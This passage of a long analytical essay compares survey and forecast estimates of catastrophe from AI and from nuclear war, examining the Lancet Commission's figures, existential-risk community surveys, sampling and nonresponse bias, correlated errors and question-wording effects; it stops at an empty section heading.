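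The Commission had no historical record from which to model the size of the risk, so it turned to forecasters. Anderson reports that the Commission's figures for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, come from the 2022 tournament. They are the medians from the tournament's own results, rounded. Treating the Commission's figures as a second estimate of the probability would therefore count the same forecasts twice. Those forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released.

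The figures are also a poor match for the threat the Commission describes, which is the malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons. Tournament participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI of any kind. If much of the 3% reflects the risk of AI acting on its own, the specialists' figure for malicious use alone must be lower.

The Commission compared threats as different as obesity and nuclear war using disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the Commission took the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst future. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes this measure as the expected loss between 2025 and 2100 that policy could change. The other 15 threats each exceed a billion DALYs, roughly the toll of two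 COVID-19 pandemics.

Obesity has the largest avoidable loss of those 15, at 23.1 billion DALYs. The Commission's baseline forecast for all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100 is 246 billion DALYs. A threat can therefore be in the class below nuclear war and still have a very large expected loss, because the top class depends on how bad the worst case could be. Dockrill cautions against adding up the losses from separate threats, because one person's ill health can have several causes and would be counted more than once.

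An expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do, so two dangers can have nearly equal expected losses for quite different reasons. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 illustrate this, though the calculation here is not the Commission's model. If a catastrophe short of extinction killed a fifth of the world's 8.2 billion people, and each death meant 50 years of healthy life lost, the total loss would be 82 billion DALYs. For extinction, it would be 410 billion.

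| Superforecasters' medians to 2100 | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe short of extinction | 3.93% | 1.75% |
| Expected loss from it | 3.2 billion DALYs | 1.4 billion DALYs |
| Chance of extinction | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Expected loss from it | 0.3 billion DALYs | 1.6 billion DALYs |
| Total expected loss | 3.5 billion DALYs | 3.0 billion DALYs |

The totals are close, but about nine-tenths of the nuclear loss comes from wars that most people survive, while just over half of the AI loss comes from extinction. A small change in the assumptions reverses the order. If the catastrophes short of extinction killed a tenth of humanity instead of a fifth, the AI loss would be larger, at 2.3 billion compared with 1.9 billion. The table also subtracts one median from another, which adds some error.

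The near tie depends on the decision to stop counting in 2100. Someone who also counts the generations that would never live after an extinction would add a far larger loss to the 0.38% extinction risk than to the 0.074% risk, and the tie would disappear. The tie also doesn't mean that the two dangers are equally likely, or that forecasters expect them equally soon.

The Commission's measure counts only losses that policy could change, so a danger that governments could halve might score as high as one twice as large that they could reduce by only a quarter. This makes the measure more useful to a health ministry but harder to read as a forecast. The AI threat is probably the least reliable part of the assessment. Some months before publication, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast page from the Washington think tank CSIS about the Commission's other co-chair, listed malicious use as a "wildcard".

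### Warnings from AI researchers in September 2026

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Anderson reports that Hubinger's colleague Jacob Coxon resigned the same day and warned that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Other well-known figures soon backed an Anthropic researcher's warning, including Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly.

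These statements reached the public as one alarm, but they concern different outcomes.

| Person | Outcome | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| Jacob Coxon | Laboratories are "gambling with our lives" | Not specified | Not specified |

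Only Hubinger's warning is precise enough to compare with the surveys. Anderson points out that his estimate is over three times what the Commission's AI experts gave for the whole century. The gap is larger over similar periods, because Hubinger's estimate covers only the decade to 2036. The same experts gave extinction a 1.1% chance by 2050, so his estimate is at least nine times theirs for a period ending about 14 years earlier. In 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, assuming rapid progress. Hubinger's estimate is at least twice that, for a much more severe event.

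Christiano's outcome is closer to disempowerment than to extinction, since people might survive a permanent loss of control. "Meaningful" could mean 2% or 30%, and "the very near term" could mean one year or five. His statement shows a change in one person's view, which most surveys don't. Chivers describes him as now seeing this risk in the very near term. When two surveys taken a few years apart give different results, readers often can't tell whether people changed their views or the organisers recruited different people.

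Earlier remarks by technology executives are even harder to compare. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI, and Elon Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. Neither figure, as quoted, has an end date. "Really, really badly" might include a permanent dictatorship or a collapse of employment as well as extinction, so Amodei could agree with Hubinger or with someone much less worried about human survival.

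Public warnings don't show how common a fear is within a profession, because the people who give them choose to speak. If five of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers speak out, the public can't tell whether 50 researchers there share their fears or 500 do. News coverage adds to the problem because journalists seldom report on a researcher who expects no disaster. Some of the September statements were also replies to a colleague's, so counting each as independent evidence would overstate how much the public learned.

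The bias could also run the other way. Employees who fear for their jobs or own shares in the company have reasons to keep quiet, so their silence might hide a good deal of worry. Correcting for either bias requires surveying a defined group of people and recording who didn't answer.

A few warnings can still matter a great deal if they come from people who have seen something outsiders haven't. Hubinger works on whether his company's models will do what their makers intend, and he presumably knows more about its unreleased systems than most panel members do. The weight his estimate deserves depends on whether he based it on that knowledge or on arguments that have been public for years, which readers can't tell from a percentage alone. Coxon's resignation is a stronger sign of conviction than a signature, since leaving a job is a bigger sacrifice than adding a name, but the sacrifice has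 no bearing on whether the fear is correct.

### Why money can go to the less likely danger

Grants and career advice may look more honest than statements, since they cost something. They reflect a judgement about where the next dollar or the next recruit would do most good, however, and that depends on more than the chance of disaster. The method behind rankings such as 80,000 Hours' breaks the question into three parts:

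$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The fractions on the right measure scale, solvability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the percentages and leaves the good that one more dollar does. The chance of a disaster affects only the scale term.

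A foundation can consistently fund AI safety while believing that a nuclear catastrophe is more likely. Suppose it thinks a nuclear catastrophe before 2035 is twice as likely as an AI catastrophe and equally bad, and that 1% more resources would solve the same share of either problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that nuclear work receives $1 billion a year. If AI safety work received $200 million, a figure invented for this example, a $10 million grant would add 1% to the nuclear field's resources or 5% to the AI field's. The AI grant would solve five times as large a share of a problem half as large, so it would do two and a half times as much good.

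The answer depends heavily on which spending counts. The charity estimates that philanthropic spending on nuclear risk is around $30 million, so another $10 million would raise it by a third. If the foundation counted only that $30 million because it thought governments and donors did very different work, nuclear work would look more than thirty times as neglected as it does with government spending included. With the AI figure and the chance of war unchanged, the nuclear grant would then do about thirteen times as much good as the AI grant.

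Actual funding decisions also show that spending can change separately from a funder's estimate of risk. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear security work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Its decision did not make nuclear war less likely, but it meant that work to prevent one would become more neglected. It would have been wrong to infer from the budget that MacArthur thought the danger had fallen, and it would be just as wrong to treat a new donor's arrival in AI safety as a forecast.

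The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made the same distinction. They ranked AI first for additional funding, but said nuclear weapons would come first if nobody were yet spending on either.

Organisations may rate a risk highly because their work depends on it. A charity that places people in AI safety jobs would lose much of its purpose if AI turned out to be harmless. Its staff chose to work there, its donors share its outlook, and an employee who came to doubt the danger would probably leave. AI companies also have an interest in warning that their product could end the world, because the warning implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

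Nuclear policy groups have these incentives too. They have staff and donors, and as public attention has moved to AI, they have had reason to show that their expertise still matters. The Federation of American Scientists ran its project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The project's conclusion that AI makes nuclear danger worse serves both organisations' interests. It may well be correct, but it is less independent of the AI-risk movement than readers might expect from the Federation's nuclear origins.

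The usual reply is that the interest often follows from the belief. People who became convinced AI was dangerous founded organisations to work on it, in some cases when the subject attracted ridicule and little money. This explains why many of them are sincere, but it doesn't remove the bias, because an organisation that starts from an honest belief can still become slow to give it up.

The tournament provides better evidence. Nuclear specialists did not rate a nuclear catastrophe as more likely than other experts did, and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of the extra money even though they had no AI safety charity to protect. The priority on AI is therefore hard to attribute to institutional interest alone. Such interest may better explain why organisations put the probability at 10% when superforecasters put it below 1%, but outsiders can't easily judge that from a published ranking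 unless the organisation also publishes the probabilities it used.

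## Surveys of the existential-risk community and who is missing from them

Organisations that put AI ahead of nuclear war seldom publish the probabilities behind their rankings, but some of the people who lead them have answered surveys. The most recent comes from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs for people working to reduce existential risk. In February 2026, before the summit, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

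The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

Respondents understood the outcome in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if no humans like those alive today remained. The 25% therefore can't be compared with the 2022 tournament's much lower medians, which were for extinction alone.

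The answers also don't show how AI ranks against nuclear war, because the question covers every cause. A nuclear war that killed everyone would count just as an AI takeover would. The answers don't give a near-term figure either, because the question covers the whole period to 2100.

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents most wanted to expand work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, mainly because respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) after 2032 tended to want fewer resources for it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought the question was ambiguous because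 some respondents may have wanted to expand everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget in which every increase requires a cut.

In the organisers' written account of the results, nuclear war appears only in respondents' comments. When asked which sub-fields most needed significant new resources, one person named nuclear security, information security and biosecurity, so nuclear security may have been among the 14 options. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy were among the most popular choices, while technical AI safety research came tenth. These answers don't show how likely respondents thought a nuclear war was.

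### The missing near-term comparison

No published survey seems to have asked staff across existential-risk organisations whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause a catastrophe in the next ten years. The closest substitute is the 2022 tournament, in which 15 existential-risk researchers forecast the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 1% by 2030, 3.08% by 2050 and 7.24% by 2100. The nuclear specialists' figures were close to these, at 1%, 3.4% and 8%.

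The two groups differed more on whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The existential-risk researchers' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was about a tenth of their median for catastrophe, while the nuclear specialists' was about a fifteenth. The researchers' worry doesn't seem to depend on an arms build-up, since the five who forecast the world's stockpile expected it to shrink to 10,200 warheads by 2040. The institute's post doesn't cover AI, so it provides only the nuclear side of the comparison.

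In an August 2023 survey, 41 people due to attend another closed meeting, for leaders of the effective altruism movement, said how the movement should divide its resources over the next five years. On average, they gave 47% to reducing existential risk from AI, 12% to reducing it from pandemics and biotechnology, and 7% to all other existential risks combined, which would include nuclear war. The gap is large, but it could reflect how much other funders already spend on reducing nuclear risk.

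A few individuals have published estimates for both dangers. The EA Forum post *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* gives a 50% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 0.3% chance from nuclear war. Its author trusted these figures more than any aggregate forecast but still called them poorly thought out. The ratio is about 170 to one, larger than Ord's hundred to one, but it also covers the whole century.

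### Two surveys published in 2021

Two earlier surveys of the community covered only AI. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The second was how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%. One person answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

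Bensinger was well connected in a small field but still overestimated how many of his colleagues shared his concern. He had predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a similar risk above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (58%) did so.

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed a similar community in August 2020, contacting 135 researchers and receiving 75 replies. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

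They also asked respondents to assume that such a catastrophe had happened and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The median for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. One of the five scenarios was a war between humans, made worse by AI and possibly fought with nuclear weapons. The median researcher assigned about a tenth of AI's existential risk to this scenario, which a nuclear analyst might partly count as nuclear risk.

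Respondents disagreed sharply, which the medians don't show. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios.

The 2021 median was 30%, three times the earlier survey's 10%. The two surveys asked different questions and also had different mixes of respondents. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. Those five averaged 80% on Bensinger's second question, while the 22 with other employers averaged 28%. Including the MIRI staff raises the mean from 28% to about 37%.

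### How people enter the sample

People often join the existential-risk field because they already think the danger is serious, so a survey of its members partly measures their reason for joining. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computer science graduates think AI could destroy humanity. If 30% of those 100 and 1% of the others go to work on AI safety, the field gains 30 worried members and nine others. Even if all 39 replied to a survey, it would find 77% of them worried, compared with 10% of all the graduates.

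Timelines show a similar pattern. The middle half of the summit respondents' dates for AGI ran from 2031 to 2036. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of the dates for full automation of human work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The different milestones and the advances in AI between the two surveys probably don't explain the whole gap. One reader of the summit results pointed out that someone who thinks AGI is very far off has less reason to become an AI safety leader. People who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend the summit.

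Invitations narrow the sample further. According to CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, a committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests for that year's meeting, and CEA asked roughly 25 other people to recommend guests from their networks. CEA wanted to include people who were less well known to the rest of the community, and the recommendations probably helped with that. But people tend to know others who share their outlook, so a harsh critic of the field may not know any of those 25 people.

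Geography may also limit who is surveyed. A reader of another survey of effective altruism leaders worked out that about half the respondents were based in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Kulveit argued that the 2026 summit survey combined several of these problems. In his account, the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, encouraged them to read memos by some of its most central figures, then polled them and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He associated the cluster with effective altruism and two of its hubs, the Constellation research centre in Berkeley and the Trajan House offices in Oxford. He guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

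The organiser who replied agreed that the guests leaned towards those views, but thought Kulveit had exaggerated the effect of the memos. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first, but soon ordered them by attendees' votes. Memos that called for more work on risks from aligned AI, such as its use to seize power, did well in those votes. The organiser also thought many attendees had finished the survey before reading the memos, but lacked full data on the timing.

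The timing matters because several memos argued for the priority that ranked first in the survey. The votes are weak evidence that guests reached that view on their own, since people chosen for similar views would tend to vote for similar memos. Comparing the answers of people who had read the memos with those of people who hadn't would be more informative.

Another critic named five schools of thought that differ from the one Kulveit described, including MIRI, academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI development. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented at the summit. The critic proposed checking whether the summit had invited each school's strongest opponents of the consensus, which is a stricter standard than counting affiliations.

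### When respondents share their sources

Members of a small field read the same authors and may not know how much those authors influence them. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums said whose views on AI timelines they relied on, and the most common answer was their own. But one person who discussed the survey said that even opinions that felt independent owed a great deal to dates they had heard from two well-known forecasters. Funding can have a similar effect. At the 2023 meeting, leaders rated how far their organisations' priorities deferred to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, and the average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally).

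If respondents rely on the same mistaken argument, their errors will be correlated, and averaging their answers won't remove the mistake. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, each person's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would provide as much information:

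$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

For the 59 summit respondents, assuming a correlation of 0.3, this is 59/18.4, or about 3.2. Their answers would then carry about as much information as those of three people who had worked separately.

| Assumed correlation | 59 respondents are worth | 1,000 respondents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

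If the correlation *r* between respondents' errors is above zero, the effective number of independent estimates cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many people reply. Nobody knows the true correlation, because measuring it would require correct answers to compare the estimates with.

A correlation of 0.3 between respondents' errors would make the summit mean much less certain than it looks. The 59 answers had a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, which gives a standard error of about three points if errors are independent. If shared errors make up 30% of the total variance, the differences between respondents reflect only the other 70%. The shared part has a standard deviation of about 24.2 × √(0.3/0.7), or 16 points, so a mean of 34% could plausibly be 16 points too high or too low. This calculation is crude because it treats respondents' disagreement as error around some best estimate,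 but it gives a sense of the scale.

The wide spread of answers at the summit doesn't rule out a large shared error. If everyone had answered 15 points too high, the answers would be just as far apart. A larger sample from the same circle would reduce the influence of individual quirks but wouldn't fix a shared error. In the foreword to the national security survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Shanahan and Reiner say its size, over 100 experts, was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction", but only the choice of people can make a sample less biased.

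### People who don't reply

People who don't answer a survey may hold different views from those who do. Even without knowing what the nonrespondents think, readers can calculate how far their answers could move the group's median.

Bensinger contacted about 117 people and 44 replied, which is too few to put any limit on the whole group's median. That median is the 59th answer when all 117 are in order. If the 73 people who didn't reply had all given higher answers than those who did, the 59th answer would be one of theirs and could be as high as 100%, and if they had all given lower answers, it could be as low as zero.

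Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 people, and 75 replied. If everyone had replied, the median would be the 68th-lowest answer. That would be the eighth-lowest of the 75 replies if the other 60 people had all given lower answers than everyone who replied, and the eighth-highest if they had all given higher answers. The group's median must lie between those two replies, assuming that all 75 people answered the question. That range contains 61 of the 75 replies, so even a response rate of 56% excludes only the seven lowest and seven highest replies.

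These limits exist only when more than half the group replies, and they narrow quickly as the response rate rises. For the 2023 leaders' meeting, 41 of the 45 people asked replied, so the median of the whole group must lie between the 19th-lowest and 23rd-lowest reply. If the 2026 summit had about 160 guests, like the one in 2023, most of them are missing from the published results, and the 59 answers put no limit on the guests' median.

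The extreme cases are unlikely, since the people who don't reply will seldom all be more worried or all less worried than those who do. But moderate differences matter too. The mean answer to Bensinger's second question was about 40%. If the 73 people who didn't reply would have averaged 10%, the mean for all 117 would be about 21%, and if they would have averaged 60%, it would be about 52%.

Bensinger checked whether his colleagues at MIRI had replied more often than others. They were about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they were only slightly overrepresented, if at all. The check is limited because 17 of the 44 respondents named no employer, and the most worried people at every organisation might still have been the most likely to reply.

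Response rates tend to be lower outside the community's core. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 attendees of a leaders' meeting answered questions about hiring and funding, while a shorter version sent to other organisations received only seven replies. One AI Impacts survey of AI researchers had a 15% response rate, and a reader of the results suspected that many unconcerned researchers hadn't opened it. The opposite bias is also possible, since researchers who think disaster is close may not want to spend time on questionnaires.

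People who do reply may also adjust their answers to fit in. One researcher recalled feeling uneasy in a 2020 survey about assigning 65% to outcomes that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%. The researcher reported 65% anyway, but others may have lowered their estimates. So even in a community that attracts worried people, the most worried members may understate their views.

### Knowledge and a better sample

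Selection can also reflect knowledge, since someone may study the case for AI risk, find it convincing and change careers because of it. Similarly, most people who study vaccines think they work, and nobody would try to correct for this by polling people who had never looked at the evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, but this may be partly because people who find the subject absurd have little reason to read about it.

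People also lower some of their risk estimates after joining the field. In the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 69% of respondents had become less worried since their first year in the field about one well-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world. They may have come to think that other AI disasters would happen first, but the result still suggests that many members revise their views after joining.

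Surveys of current members of the existential-risk community can't show how much their views reflect what they know and how much they reflect who chose to join and stay, because people who study the arguments and reject them usually do something else. A better survey would find people who had left AI safety work, or had seriously considered it and declined, and ask them why.

A more representative survey would start with a list of everyone eligible, including staff of existential-risk organisations, nuclear policy institutes and university machine learning departments. Researchers would draw names at random from each group, follow up with people who didn't answer and publish a response rate for each group. Everyone would estimate the risks from both AI and nuclear weapons, using the same death toll and end date, such as 2035. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have shown that researchers can recruit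 military officers and nuclear policy specialists, whom the summit surveys mostly miss.

Surveying several communities would help even without more respondents. Suppose 30 people came from existential-risk organisations and 29 from nuclear policy, and their errors correlated at 0.3 within each group but not between groups. Their average would carry about as much information as the average of six independent people, compared with three if all 59 came from one group. The gain would be smaller if both groups had learned about AI from the same few writers.

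*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* recommends that existential-risk researchers make more use of Delphi studies and other structured elicitation. It also finds that these researchers often rely on figures from poorly executed methods when sounder estimates exist. The study by Saeri and colleagues shows that a large Delphi is feasible, but its experts rated only risks in their own field. To compare AI with nuclear war, every expert would have to rate both.

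A Delphi study can also create some of the dependence between answers that it is supposed to overcome, because participants read each other's reasons before revising. Researchers should therefore collect the first answers before sharing any reasons or memos, and publish both the first and final answers.

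## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Even a perfectly representative sample would give different answers to differently worded questions. To measure this effect, researchers can randomly split one group of respondents and give each part a different version of a question. Because the split is random, a large difference in the answers must come from the wording. Comparing two separate surveys gives much weaker evidence, because the respondents and the date differ too. The best randomised evidence is only about AI.

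### Three versions of the extinction question

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 edition of their survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They wrote three versions of the question and randomly assigned one to each respondent.

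| Stated cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the outcome in the second version can't be more likely than the outcome in the first. The researchers who saw the second version nevertheless gave higher answers. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022. Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, because respondents don't have to think of a way for things to go wrong themselves.

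The median doubled even though the share of researchers who answered 10% or more ranged only from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three versions. The 51.4% must be from the version about control, since only its median reached 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

Adding a 100-year limit to the question left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, a difference that could be chance. Researchers may expect any extinction from AI to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the date. If they ignored the limit, their answers to a question about 2035 might also reflect general worry more than a forecast for that period. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave very different forecasts for 2030 and 2100, but they forecast both dates, which draws attention to the difference.

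Wording had a much larger effect on when researchers expected powerful AI. Grace and colleagues asked half of them for the probability that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by certain years. They gave the other half certain probabilities and asked for the year by which each would be reached. The first group's combined answers gave a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's gave a 50% chance within 17 years. With both groups combined, the chance reached 50% in 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead, it reached 50% in 2116, although the two milestones seem nearly the same.

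Surveys of catastrophic risk usually name a date and ask for a probability, the format that produced the later dates for powerful AI. If the same effect holds for catastrophe questions, asking for the year by which a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening would make the near-term risk look higher. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

Nearly all the respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they assumed that machines able to do every task would exist someday and divided 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%. That mean is lower than the 16.2% in the first row of the table, though one would expect it to be higher, because this question assumes very powerful AI and covers a wider set of bad outcomes. The same pool of people answered both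 questions, so a difference between samples can't explain the gap. Having to give some probability to good outcomes may have made respondents more careful about how much they gave to the worst.

### Percentages, odds and answer boxes

In the 2022 tournament's public survey, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. According to AI Impacts, Karger and colleagues also tried showing people the odds of a few rare events, including one in 300,000 for death by lightning, before asking them to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that college graduates' answers to the two versions differed by a factor of nearly a million. A difference that large would turn 2% into about one in 50 million.

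The method changed both the answer format and the examples. Writing "1 in X" lets people express tiny probabilities without counting decimal places, while the lightning example gives them a reference point for a small risk. An example with a probability of one in ten might have pulled answers up instead. A better test would vary the format and the examples separately and include some common events.

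Grace doubts that the AI researchers who wrote 5% meant something minuscule. In her view, a person who thought the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also answered well above 10%, which is hard to read as a clumsy way of expressing a tiny chance. Those who had thought most about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher answers, although they presumably had more chances to consider other rare events.

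These are decent reasons to think that the format didn't create the researchers' 5%. They are weaker for the public's 2%, since the public has less practice with probabilities. A change of format distorts the ranking of AI against nuclear war most when it affects only one of the two questions. If both answers fell by the same factor, the order would stay the same.

Offering ranges as answers can also hide disagreement. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) reused the first AI Impacts question at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, but offered seven ranges instead of a blank space. The lowest was "Under 5%", which they counted as 2.5% when calculating averages. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible and someone who puts it at 4% would both tick that box. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% from the tournament would also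 both fall in that range, so a survey with these options couldn't detect their disagreement.

The median answer at the talk was in the 40–60% range beforehand and the 60–80% range afterwards, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Little of that difference can be attributed to wording. The 89 people had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. Kestin and Soares had also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. The question was therefore conditional, like LEAP's questions about slow and rapid progress, and a person who expects governments to step in could give a much lower unconditional answer.

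### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers that a team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 researchers wrote an answer. The team read the answers and assigned each one to up to three categories.

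| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% is a share of people, while the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability. If 100 researchers all gave extinction a 5% chance and regarded AI-generated misinformation as certain, they might all name misinformation as their greatest worry. The median probability of extinction would then be 5%, and the share naming extinction would be zero.

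Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Of those who rated a list of scenarios, 86% also thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The results are still in some tension. Taken literally, a 5% chance that everyone dies means about 410 million expected deaths, so a person who believed it might be expected to put it first. Some researchers may worry more about harms that are already happening or that they could do something about. Others may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" without having thought through what it implies. Answers to the open question don't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason not to treat every 5% as a considered forecast.

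O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives, which is fair as a claim about priorities. Karanam, the lead coder, went further by answering the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". But respondents who could name only one worry had no way to show that they had others. The categories matter too, since someone who feared losing control of AI could be counted under "alignment and control" instead of "existential risk".

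*Introducing LEAP*, an early summary of LEAP, also confused shares of people with probabilities. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had been asked to predict what other panellists would say. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to call progress rapid while being sure that progress would not be rapid. The organisers corrected the description after a reader objected.

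### Lists that supply the worry

The London researchers also asked their respondents to choose from a list of possible negative effects. Respondents most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime, as the public had in a British government survey. When respondents had to think of a single worry themselves, only 4.0% mentioned privacy, 1.1% training data, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud. Some worries about cybercrime may have been counted under "malicious use", but the list clearly reminded respondents of concerns that few would have put first. Not all of the difference comes from prompting, because respondents could also choose more than one effect from the list.

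A poll that asks directly about AI and extinction has the same effect, but stronger. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The poll appeared in September 2026, shortly after warnings from Hubinger and other AI researchers, so the danger was already in the news. The result shows that most Americans will acknowledge the danger when someone raises it, but not how many would have mentioned AI unprompted or whether they would have mentioned nuclear war first.

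Pollsters have also asked people whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which names nuclear war as well as AI. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of the people at the Harvard talk before it began. Because the wording was identical, the difference must come from who answered and when. Neither signing the statement nor agreeing with it shows which danger a person ranks higher.

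A survey could ask a random half of a national sample to name the greatest threats to humanity in their own words, and ask the other half to choose from a list that includes both AI and nuclear war. If the list increased AI's share of answers more than nuclear war's, AI's lower rank in the open answers would partly reflect how readily people think of it. Separate polls of Britons and Americans that use different formats can't show this, because a difference in the results could come from the country or the format.

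### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

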